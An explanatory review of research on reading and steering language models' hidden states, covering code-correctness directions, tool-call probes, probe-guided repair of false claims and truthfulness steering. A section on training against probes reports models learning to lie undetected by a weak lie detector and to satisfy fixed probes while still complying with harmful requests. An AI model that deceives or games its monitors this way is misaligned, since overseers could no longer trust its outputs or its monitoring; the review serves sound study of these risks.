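Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues do not state which values of k they averaged over, but the reported gains can't be for k = 1. At k = 1 on BigCodeBench, random selection solved 5.7% of tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, below its pass@1 of 7.4%. For OpenCoder 8B the figures were 7.6% and 11.4%. A system that returns one program needs the k = 1 results, which look much less impressive. Averaged over the four models, the percentages of tasks solved were:

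| How the program was chosen from ten | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.7 | 4.6 |
| Highest average log-probability | 57.5 | 4.4 |
| RankEF | 56.6 | 5.4 |
| Direction fitted on the same benchmark | 56.4 | 3.5 |
| Direction fitted on MBPP+, a set of beginner tasks | 41.1 | 5.2 |
| Direction fitted on synthetic tasks | 59.5 | 5.5 |

The average pass@1 on HumanEval was 59.9%, so writing ten programs and ranking them was no better than writing one at a low temperature. The BigCodeBench scores are low partly because the test included only tasks that three larger models had failed. Those scores differ by a few tasks out of 367, and the researchers note that few of their ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

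### How much the direction depends on its construction

In August 2026, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested 576 configurations on the same four models and two benchmarks. They varied how the direction was computed, which tokens it used, the wording of the prompts and the source of the training pairs. The test was again to pick the reference solution from four programs. Average accuracy, in percent, depended strongly on where the training pairs came from:

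| Source of training pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+ | 35 | 43 |
| Synthetic tasks | 22 | 42 |

On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on synthetic tasks did no better than guessing.

The difference of means generally beat the first principal component on both benchmarks, but only this choice of construction method carried over. The best choice of tokens reversed, so a developer who tuned the method on one benchmark would choose the wrong setting for the other. With neutral prompts and a difference of means, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% for the last token. On HumanEval, averaging gave 50–64%, compared with 65–75% for the last token.

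Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the first principal component keeps only the largest source of variation, which may be length or formatting. Centring can make this worse. Suppose the differences for two pairs are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), so the difference of means uses the first number, which separates both pairs. Centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component is (0, 1), which ignores the first number. This happens when the subtraction always runs in the same order, such as correct minus incorrect. Mixing the order would keep some of the average difference.

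### Why cleaner training pairs did not help

A correct program and a failed attempt often differ in algorithm, variable names and style as well as in the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues expected that removing these other differences would give a better direction, so they made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests.

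The resulting directions were good at telling a correct program from its altered copy, with an accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. They did much worse when they had to choose among independently written programs:

| Training pairs | Four-way choice, BigCodeBench | Four-way choice, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Reference solutions and altered copies | 19.6% | 47.6% |

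Adding reworded versions of the buggy programs that failed in the same way changed little. Some of the loss on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer, since the layer that best detected small alterations was not the best for comparing independent programs. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising an altered copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt. An altered copy shares almost all of its code with the original, so their hidden states differ mostly because of one local edit. A real failed attempt may use the wrong algorithm throughout, with no single line looking out of place.

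Another possible explanation is that a direction could score well by detecting the style of the benchmark's reference solutions, because the correct option was always a reference solution and models wrote all the wrong ones. Altered copies keep that style, so a direction trained on them can't learn this shortcut.

Some of the earlier results fit this explanation. When Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues chose the program with the highest average log-probability, they picked the BigCodeBench reference solution only 5–6% of the time, far below chance. The models assigned clearly lower probability to the reference solutions than to the failed attempts, so the two kinds of program were easy to tell apart. On HumanEval the same method picked the reference solution 21–37% of the time, which suggests a weaker difference in style. The directions trained on altered copies also lost little accuracy there.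 In the ranking experiment, where each model wrote all the candidates itself, the direction fitted on BigCodeBench did slightly worse than random selection for all four models. These results don't prove that the directions relied on style, and a test in which models write both the correct and the incorrect programs would be more convincing.

### Difficult problems and wrong programs

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, ran such a test on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They compared the correctness direction with other scores, fitting each on programs in one language and testing it on another. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. Selecting a program requires comparing candidates for the same problem, and within those groups the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64.

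Much of the signal came from the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, probes tested in the language they were trained on had an overall AUROC of 0.891 when they read the hidden state before the model had written any code, and 0.886 when they read it after the model had seen the finished program. On gpt-oss, trained scores ranked programs for the same problem fairly well in the language they were fitted on (0.69–0.78), but they lost this advantage in a new language.

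The model's own probability that a program is correct, a score like P(True), was a strong alternative. It needs no labelled programs, and its performance barely dropped when the language changed. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, it also ranked programs for the same problem better than the other tested scores, with an AUROC of 0.629.

### Choosing the parameters of a tool call

Language models often act through tool calls, which are requests to other software with named parameters. For example, a model requesting a database's performance data for 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time might have to copy the database's ID from an earlier result and convert the times to 19:00 and 01:00 UTC. A format check would miss most mistakes in such calls. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.1% of the failed calls from seven leading models broke the format rules. Running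 a call to test it may also be unsafe if the call deletes or changes something.

Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the model writes each parameter value. On ParamBench, their own set of cloud-networking tasks, the probe predicted whether the value would be correct with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the token log-probability. The model then wrote one call with greedy decoding and several by sampling, and they scored each call by averaging the probe's scores for its parameters.

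Choosing a whole call can't produce a correct one if every candidate contains a mistake. One might have the right ID and the wrong start time, while another has the reverse. Yu and colleagues therefore also chose each value separately, from whichever candidate had the highest probe score for that parameter. The model may never have written the combined call, so this method can succeed even when the oracle accuracy for whole candidates is zero. It can also combine values that don't belong together. A third method kept the values from greedy decoding and used the probe to decide which parameters to leave out.

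On ParamBench, the base version of Qwen3-14B got 28.3% of calls exactly right with greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose whole calls added 6.1 percentage points, and using it to choose individual values added 7.5. Choosing by log-probability reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples filtered by the probe, greedy decoding reached 35.8%. Leaving out doubtful parameters then worked best, raising accuracy to 44.4%.

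Average gains across models and datasets were smaller:

| Models | Greedy decoding | With the probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 28.1% | 32.3% | 4.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 34.7% | 39.4% | 4.6 |

Most of the improvement was on ParamBench, where models without fine-tuning gained 5.2 to 9.9 points. They gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points on ComplexFuncBench, another set of tool calls. On a subset of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, choosing among 13 candidates lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 75.5%, while choosing among 49 raised it from 76.1% to 77.7%. The probe also has to be trained for each dataset, since its AUROC fell to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B on a different dataset.

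The probe reads the hidden state before each value, so two calls that first differ in the start time get the same score for that parameter. Only their scores for later parameters can differ.

### What hidden states add to tests

Running programs also makes majority vote possible again, because different programs can produce the same output, and the vote doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes two examples, each with 16 candidate programs run on ten generated inputs. In one, a score based on agreement between outputs separated all seven correct programs from the nine wrong ones.

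In the other, the programs had to calculate 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the result was above a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs, but two were wrong. For N = 2 and M = 29, they printed 1,073,741,823 instead of "inf". None of the ten inputs fell in the narrow range that would have exposed the error, so agreement could not distinguish these two from the correct programs.

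A second signal can help in such cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, studied programs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Nine models each wrote ten candidates for 156 problems. Their selectors did not use hidden states, but the results show how much depends on the quality of the tests:

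| Method | Problems solved, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| One program from greedy decoding | 54.0% |
| Tests written by the same model | 54.7% |
| Tests written by GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Trained judge that reads the code | 62.8% |
| Generated tests and trained judge | 65.1% |
| Oracle | 71.3% |

The combined method first groups programs with identical test results. It scores each group as 0.6 times the share of tests passed plus 0.4 times the judge's highest rating in the group, then returns the highest-rated program in the top-scoring group. Yang and colleagues found that showing the judge the test results first made the selection worse, because its ratings then tended to follow those results.

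A hidden-state score could replace the judge and use much less compute, but it would have to rank programs for the same problem well, and Campos and colleagues found it weak at this. When a thorough test suite is available, the score is mainly useful for reducing the number of programs to run. For Mistral 7B on HumanEval, the five programs that Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues ranked highest included a correct one for 64.5% of tasks, compared with 67.8% for all ten. Testing only those five would halve the number of runs and reduce the share of tasks solved by 3.3 percentage points. Fitting the direction took about four seconds, while RankEF needed 162 GPU-hours to generate its training programs and train the ranker.

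When there are no tests, the same ranking can give a human reviewer a shortlist, but there is little evidence that the top-ranked program is better than a single program sampled at a low temperature. Campos and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which problems need further checking. If all ten programs for a problem score poorly, writing tests or using a stronger model may serve a developer better than returning the best of the ten.

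## Finding and repairing false claims in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of factual claims. Choosing the best of several whole answers is of limited use, because nearly every one will have some errors, and different answers will have them in different places. Yu and colleagues avoided a similar problem in tool calls by choosing each parameter separately. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) takes a comparable approach to prose. It uses probes to find claims that are probably false, asks the model to propose repairs, and uses more probes to choose among them. It also trains the model on the probe scores.

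The system was tested on Google's Gemma 3 12B IT, whose answers contained about 64 checkable claims each, 17 or 18 of them false. The complete system reduced the number of false claims by 58%. Most of that reduction comes from training the model and from letting it read its own repairs while it writes the rest of the answer, and very little comes from choosing among repairs.

### From a claim to a repair

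The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote four answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then extracted about 5 million claims and checked them with web searches. It found support for 65% of the claims and marked 23% as unsupported, which the study treats as false. The remaining 12% were undecided, often because two checks of the same claim gave different results.

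Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train the probes. The system then works through an answer as follows:

1. A localisation probe estimates, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. This divides the text into claims.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. At 0.7 or above, the system flags the claim.
3. Gemma reviews the flagged claim and proposes to keep, retract or correct it.
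4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that the proposal resolves the error.

These probes are more complex than the linear ones in the earlier cases. The localisation probe is a small transformer, and the other three learn which tokens to give the most weight.

In one answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then wrote that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition that year and told the reader to check the source. The Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019. Gemini counted the retraction as successful because it withdrew the wrong date, although it didn't give the right one. In another answer, Gemma invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and then denied that the case existed. Gemini counted that retraction as a failure.

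Before training, Gemma was bad at repairing false claims. It proposed keeping 39% of those it reviewed, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, though 69% of its retractions succeeded. Prasad and colleagues therefore trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For each flagged claim, Gemma proposed 32 repairs, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward came mainly from the probes, but a copy of Gemma without this training also checked that each repair was readable and specific.

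Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and the model learned to retract first. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. The reward already capped retractions lower than corrections, and an adjustable penalty held retractions to a target of 40% of repairs. By the end of training, the model corrected 17% and correctly retracted 36% when it made one proposal per claim.

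### Following 100 false claims

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% reduction into 10 percentage points from training, 35 from placing repairs in the running text and 13 from the repairs themselves. The table applies their average results to 100 false claims in the untrained model's answers:

| Stage | False claims |
|---|---|
| Answers from the untrained model | 100 |
| Answers from the trained model, before any repairs | 90 |
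| Answers written with repairs in the running text | 55 |
| Of these 55, missed by the probes | 24 |
| Caught and corrected | 7 |
| Caught and correctly retracted | 11 |
| Caught but not resolved | 13 |
| True claims spoiled by a repair | 5 |
| **Remaining errors (24 + 13 + 5)** | **42** |

The number of false claims drops from 90 to 55 because the system inserts each repair directly after the flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there. The 35 claims that disappear at this stage are errors the model would otherwise have made later in the answer. Each flagged claim stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". An average answer contains about six such interruptions.

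The probes catch 56% of the false claims (recall), and 85% of the claims they flag are false (precision). The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, where Gemini had already marked the start and end of each claim. In use, the localisation probe has to find those boundaries, and both probes read the hidden states of a model that has changed since they were trained. Prasad and colleagues did not tune the 0.7 threshold for this setting. A lower threshold would catch more false claims but also flag more true ones.

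Of the false claims that the probes catch, the model fixes 22%, correctly retracts 36% and leaves 42% unresolved. It also alters nearly every true claim that the probes flag by mistake. Before training, the model kept 29–43% of such claims, depending on the run. Training gave positive rewards only for corrections and retractions, so the model stopped keeping claims.

The 58% figure counts every altered true claim as a new error. That is somewhat harsh, since needlessly telling a reader to check a fact does less harm than stating a false one. But it also counts a retraction as a full success, and only about 7 of the original 100 false claims are replaced with correct ones. The answers also contain fewer claims, 59 on average instead of 64, so the reduction per claim is about 55%.

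### What remains without each part

The paper's detailed results also show how the system performs when parts of it are missing. With only one proposed repair per claim, the total reductions in false claims are:

| | Repairs kept separate from the text | Repairs placed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6% | 31% |
| Trained model | 31% | 57% |

Training the model and placing repairs in the text each add about 25 percentage points to the reduction, with or without the other. Choosing the best of 32 proposals increases the trained model's reduction only slightly, from 31% to 33% with separate repairs and from 57% to 58% with repairs in the text. It helps the untrained model more, from 6% to 12% with separate repairs. Training has probably already taught the model to write the kind of repair that the probes would score highest.

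The full system loses 25 points when the repairs are removed from the text, compared with 35 in the breakdown. When the model doesn't read its repairs, it makes more false claims later, but the system can still repair some of those directly, which raises the contribution of the repairs themselves from 13 to 23 points.

Keeping repairs in the model's context as it writes helps even when the repairs are poor. The untrained model resolved only 21% of the false claims that the probes caught, yet it made about a quarter fewer false claims when its own repairs were in context. The repairs may prevent later claims from building on the errors, or the repeated interruptions may make the model more cautious in general. Inserting similar phrases after randomly chosen claims would help distinguish these explanations.

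Prasad and colleagues found that the interruptions derailed about 3% of answers. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the trained model repaired a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

In a single run, fine-tuning Gemma directly on the repair data, without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of 39.4% with repairs in the text and 9.6% with separate repairs. Reinforcement learning did much better in both settings and barely changed the model's scores on most standard benchmarks. The largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

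### Probe scores against written judgments

To choose among several proposals, the system first takes a majority vote on whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. It then returns the proposal with the highest probe score among those that chose the winning action. Prasad and colleagues compared this with having Gemma grade its own proposals in writing on a scale from 1 to 10. Both methods chose from the same proposals by the untrained model. The table shows the percentage of caught false claims that the chosen repair resolved:

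| Proposals per claim | Chosen by probe | Chosen by written grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 21.1 |
| 32 | 30.7 | 21.8 |
| 256 | 34.5 | 21.8 |

The probes' lead over the written grades at 256 proposals is nearly 15 percentage points in the paper's text but 12.6 in its detailed results. Most of the lead comes from better corrections. The probes raised the share of errors fixed from 4% to 14%, while the written grades raised it only to 6%.

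Some of the improvement in both columns comes from the vote, which almost always rules out keeping the claim once there are many proposals. Choosing at random among the proposals for the winning action would show how much the scores add. Written grades are also a weak baseline, because a ten-point scale produces many ties. A score like P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues used for short answers, might have narrowed the gap.

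Written grades worked even worse as a training signal. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma on its own grades, and it made more false claims than before.

### Cost and independence of the results

Probes are much cheaper to run than a grader that searches the web. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the repairs in the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees alone, at $35 per thousand requests for 32,768 repairs per step. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost about $3,818, or 90 times less. Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards* puts the cost lower, at about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

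The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same fee per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. Including it reduces the cost advantage for a single training run from 90 times to less than 6 times, although later runs could reuse the labels.

Gemini both supplied those labels and graded the final results. If it tends to mark a certain kind of true claim as false, the probes will learn the same mistake, and the evaluation will count the resulting repairs as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own searches, but they do not report how often Gemini was wrong. They all work at Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the method. An evaluation by outside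 researchers with a different grader would be more convincing.

### Training a model against a probe

Training a model to raise a probe's score may improve the model's behaviour, but it can also make the probe unreliable. As with steering, a change to the hidden states can raise the score without improving the answer. Later layers could learn to ignore the change, so the model would write the same answer as before.

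Prasad and colleagues prevent this by computing the rewards with a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's text, and the probes read the copy's hidden states. A change in the trained model's hidden states can then affect the reward only if it changes the text. The model could still learn to write repairs that the probes overrate, which is ordinary reward hacking, but Gemini's grades suggest that this was not the main effect. With one proposal per claim and repairs kept separate, the share of caught false claims that the model resolved rose from 17% to 52%.

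They then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. Choosing among 32 proposals with the trained model's own hidden states resolved 55.3% of caught false claims, compared with 55.5% with the frozen copy's. A developer therefore doesn't have to run both models after training.

Goodfire takes the result as evidence that the model could change its behaviour much more easily than its representations. But the reward never depended on the model's own hidden states, so the model had no incentive to change its representations. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the reward did depend on those states.

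It also tests only whether the probes still rank repairs similarly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that the ranking can hold while the scores shift. That study used a probe to detect whether a problem's answer could be derived from the information given, with a positive score meaning that it could. After reinforcement learning that did not involve the probe, its AUROC was still 0.92–0.99 in ten runs. However, the average score for problems without a derivable answer was now also positive, so the original cut-off would have misclassified many of them. Goodfire's classification probe also relies on a fixed cut-off, but it caught 61% of false claims after training, compared with 62% before, with repairs kept separate in both cases.

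### Evidence from other studies

A model can still become dishonest when its training relies on hidden states read from a frozen model. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a linear probe to detect lies from the hidden states of the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the probe to label pairs of truthful and deceptive responses, scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. A second model learned to predict these scores and supplied the reward for training.

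When the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their responses, mostly undetected. With a probe that caught 95%, 8% of responses were lies. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model also reduced lying, as did training on existing pairs of responses, which gives the model less opportunity to discover what the probe misses.

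Goodfire's classification probe catches only about 60% of false claims, but the training set-up Prasad and colleagues used with it is safer than Cundy and Gleave's in one important respect, because the model gains nothing from a false claim that goes unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues reward only the repair of claims that the probes have already flagged. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth, to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood.

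*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the riskier arrangement, in which the probes read the hidden states of the model being trained and the training algorithm can adjust those states directly. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy them completely but continued to comply with harmful requests. Updating the probes after every training step worked much better. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type.

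The updated probes also made models less harmful, with a better trade-off against general ability than steering. But the training signal did not specify what a good response looks like. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other models often produced disrupted text.

After training, the researchers fitted new probes from scratch, and these detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as probes on the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy. Developers who want to use probes as monitors after training may therefore be able to replace an outdated probe, as long as the model still represents the property. But fitting a new probe requires fresh hidden states and reliable labels, and developers can't tell from the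 old probe alone that it has stopped working.

In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) also used an internal score as a reward, to train systems that answer questions from supplied documents. The reward combined the correctness of the answer with a penalty from a frozen classifier, which estimated the risk of a false answer from the strength of the model's attention outputs. The share of answers with unsupported claims was lower than in the strongest similar system by 10.7 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 5.6 on Llama 3 8B and 3.3 on Llama 2 13B. These results support the general idea of rewarding a model with an internal score, but the study did not test Goodfire's probes or its repair process.

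The other study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, reported a negative result in robotics. Its reward came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features that are easier to interpret. Some of these features were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing among candidate movements by this reward produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often.

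## Steering toward truthful answers

Goodfire's system checks for false claims after the model has written them, whereas steering is meant to make the model write true ones from the start. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) did this by shifting the outputs of a few dozen of the model's components at every token. The method was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. For LLaMA 7B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 30.5% to 43.5%.

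Even then, putting example answers in the prompt worked better, with a score of 49.5%. On several later models, the original method gives worse results than no steering, and newer versions recover only a moderate gain. Some of the improvement seems to come from more cautious wording.

### Choosing heads and shifting them

Each layer's attention part has several heads, which work in parallel and each add their result to the residual stream. LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads, and each outputs 128 numbers per token. Li and colleagues steered these outputs instead of the residual stream so they could leave most heads alone.

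To find the relevant heads, Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran each pair through the model, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe on each head. Many probes did no better than chance on held-out pairs. The best one, on the 18th head of layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, about 5% of all heads.

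For each of these heads, they took the difference between its mean outputs for true and false answers and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v. They then measured the standard deviation s of the head's outputs along this direction. While the model writes, the method changes the head's output h at every token:

h' = h + α s v

The steering strength α is the same for all heads. The factor s is there because some heads produce much larger numbers than others. With α = 15, the value used for LLaMA, a head with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a shift of 3, and a head with a standard deviation of 2 gets a shift of 30.

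A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside the normal range, but the model still works because each head contributes little to the residual stream. Shifting the heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions hardly changed the scores. Since the added vectors are the same for every input, a developer can store them in the model's constant terms, and steering then requires no extra computation.

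### Truthfulness and informativeness

A model could avoid every falsehood on TruthfulQA by refusing to answer. The benchmark therefore uses two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges, one for whether an answer is true and one for whether it is informative, and multiplies the two rates. The table shows the results in percent, with informativeness worked out from the other two columns:

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Product |
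|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 47.1 | 77 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, steered | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, examples and steering | 53.5 | 96 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 99 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6 | 98 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 93 | 51.5 |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6 | 84 | 74.0 |

Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, show larger gains than LLaMA. However, Li and colleagues built the directions for these two models from half of the questions, compared with 5% for the LLaMA results.

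As α increases, the model gives more true answers and also replies "I have no comment" more often. The product of truthfulness and informativeness rises at first and then falls. The reply comes from the standard TruthfulQA prompt, which contains an instruction to use it unless completely certain, along with an example.

The product can also overstate how many answers are both true and informative, because refusals count as true. If half of a model's answers are refusals and the other half are informative but false, the product is 25% even though no answer is both. In the worst case, where every uninformative answer in the table counted as true, the share of answers that were both would have risen from 28% to 38% for LLaMA, from 32% to 64% for Alpaca and from 48% to 72% for Vicuna. Refusals would then account for almost half of LLaMA's gain in truthfulness but only about 5% of Alpaca's.

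Li and colleagues also published answers with and without steering. On the 48 questions in three of the 38 categories (subjective questions, superstitions and weather), steering made 18 of 34 false answers true (53%) and 1 of 14 true answers false (7%). For example, the model wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but with steering it wrote that the pieces will break.

Some of these corrections are doubtful. When asked for cities that get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model named New York and Miami, and the steered model gave only Seattle's rainfall. This was graded as a change from false to true. In another supposed correction, the steered model described winters in London and New York as similar, although New York's are colder and snowier according to the reference answer.

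Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. For Vicuna, the average loss per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about half.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

Li and colleagues also tried steering along the probe weights, using the best strength for each direction:

| Direction | Truthful | Product |
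|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Random | 32.3 | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Difference of means | 45.1 | 42.3 |

The probe weights are the direction trained to separate true from false answers, yet they achieve only about a third of the gain. Correlated features can cause this, because a probe also gives weight to numbers that merely cancel noise. Suppose a statement's hidden state is (1 + n, 0.1n) if it is true and (−1 + n, 0.1n) if it is false, where n depends on the topic. The topic affects both numbers, and a probe with weights (1, −10) cancels it to give exactly 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. To make a false statement look true to this probe, its score has to rise by 2. There are two obvious ways to do that:

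| Vector added | Rise in probe score | Rise in first number |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means: (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Along the probe weights: (0.02, −0.198) | 2 | 0.02 |

If the later layers use the first number to determine the output, the second vector has one hundredth of the effect of the first, even though the probe's score is the same for both. The two vectors would work equally well if the later layers used the same combination as the probe, so an experiment is needed to find out which combination they use.

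*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compares two steering directions, a probe's weights and the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Both came from statements about cities, and each was scaled so that adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one according to its own probe. The model then had to label statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as the claim that "fruta" means "goat", as true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model becomes as confident in a false statement as in a true one, the probe weights scored 0.13 on LLaMA 2 13B and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate at classifying the statements. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap varies between models.

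In November 2026, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave a more general explanation. For a probe fitted by least squares, and directions that are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on each direction is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/N)

N is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a large weight from a small chance correlation. For example, a direction with a covariance of 0.0002 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 2, while one with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets only 0.5. With λ/N = 0.01, the weights fall to 0.02 and 0.495.

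Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with people's birth years. They replaced the part of the model's hidden state for one person that lay along the probe direction with the same part for another person, then checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years most accurately, but using its direction for the replacement left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitable penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction optimised for steering. As the penalty grows, the probe direction approaches that of the covariance between the hidden states and the target, which for true-or-false labels is the difference-of-means direction.

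### Better heads and single numbers

The choice of heads can matter more than the choice of direction. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the difference of means but replaced the linear probes that rank the heads. For each head, they trained an autoencoder, a network that here compresses the head's output into a short sequence of codes from a small set and then reconstructs it. Two other networks learned which sequences are typical of true and of false answers. They steered most strongly the heads whose codes best separated true from false answers, as measured by AUROC.

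They compared the methods on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which counts a question as correct if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than each of the false ones. The figures are percentages:

| Model | No steering | Original method | *REAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
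| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| **Average** | **33.5** | **31.4** | **40.2** |

The paper's largest reported gain is 81.5%, for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. That gain is relative to the original method, which had cut the model's accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. Compared with no steering, *REAL* improves this model's accuracy by 4.2 points, and it improves accuracy by an average of 6.7 points across all seven models. The original method does slightly worse on average than no steering.

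Zhan and colleagues suspect that the original method fails on newer models because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. This can't fully explain the failure, since Qwen3 8B also uses grouped-query attention and improved with the original method in another study, although on different tasks.

How the vector is made still seems to matter more than which heads it is added to. LoFiT, which trains the vectors instead of computing them from averages, reached 54.5–59.6% on the three Llama models for which Zhan and colleagues report LoFiT results. Switching to the heads chosen by *REAL* added only about 1.4 points.

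In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) steered individual numbers within a head's output. In one head of Llama 2 7B Chat, steering all 128 numbers with the original method raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 71.6%. Steering only the 84th number raised it to 74.5%, because steering some of the others reduced accuracy.

To find useful numbers, Feng and colleagues compared pairs of good and bad answers and counted how often each number was higher for the good one. They picked at most 100 that differed most consistently, and multiplied each by a factor instead of adding a constant. These are the average accuracies on five sets of commonsense and mathematics questions, using the better of two versions of the method for each model:

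| Model | No steering | Original method | Single numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6 | 80.2 | 83.2 |

On Gemma, steering randomly chosen numbers gave 79.1%, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right ones. The results support the idea that smaller interventions can work better. But none of these tasks measures truthfulness as TruthfulQA defines it, so the results don't show whether smaller interventions would make a model's statements more truthful.

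### The comparison with prompting

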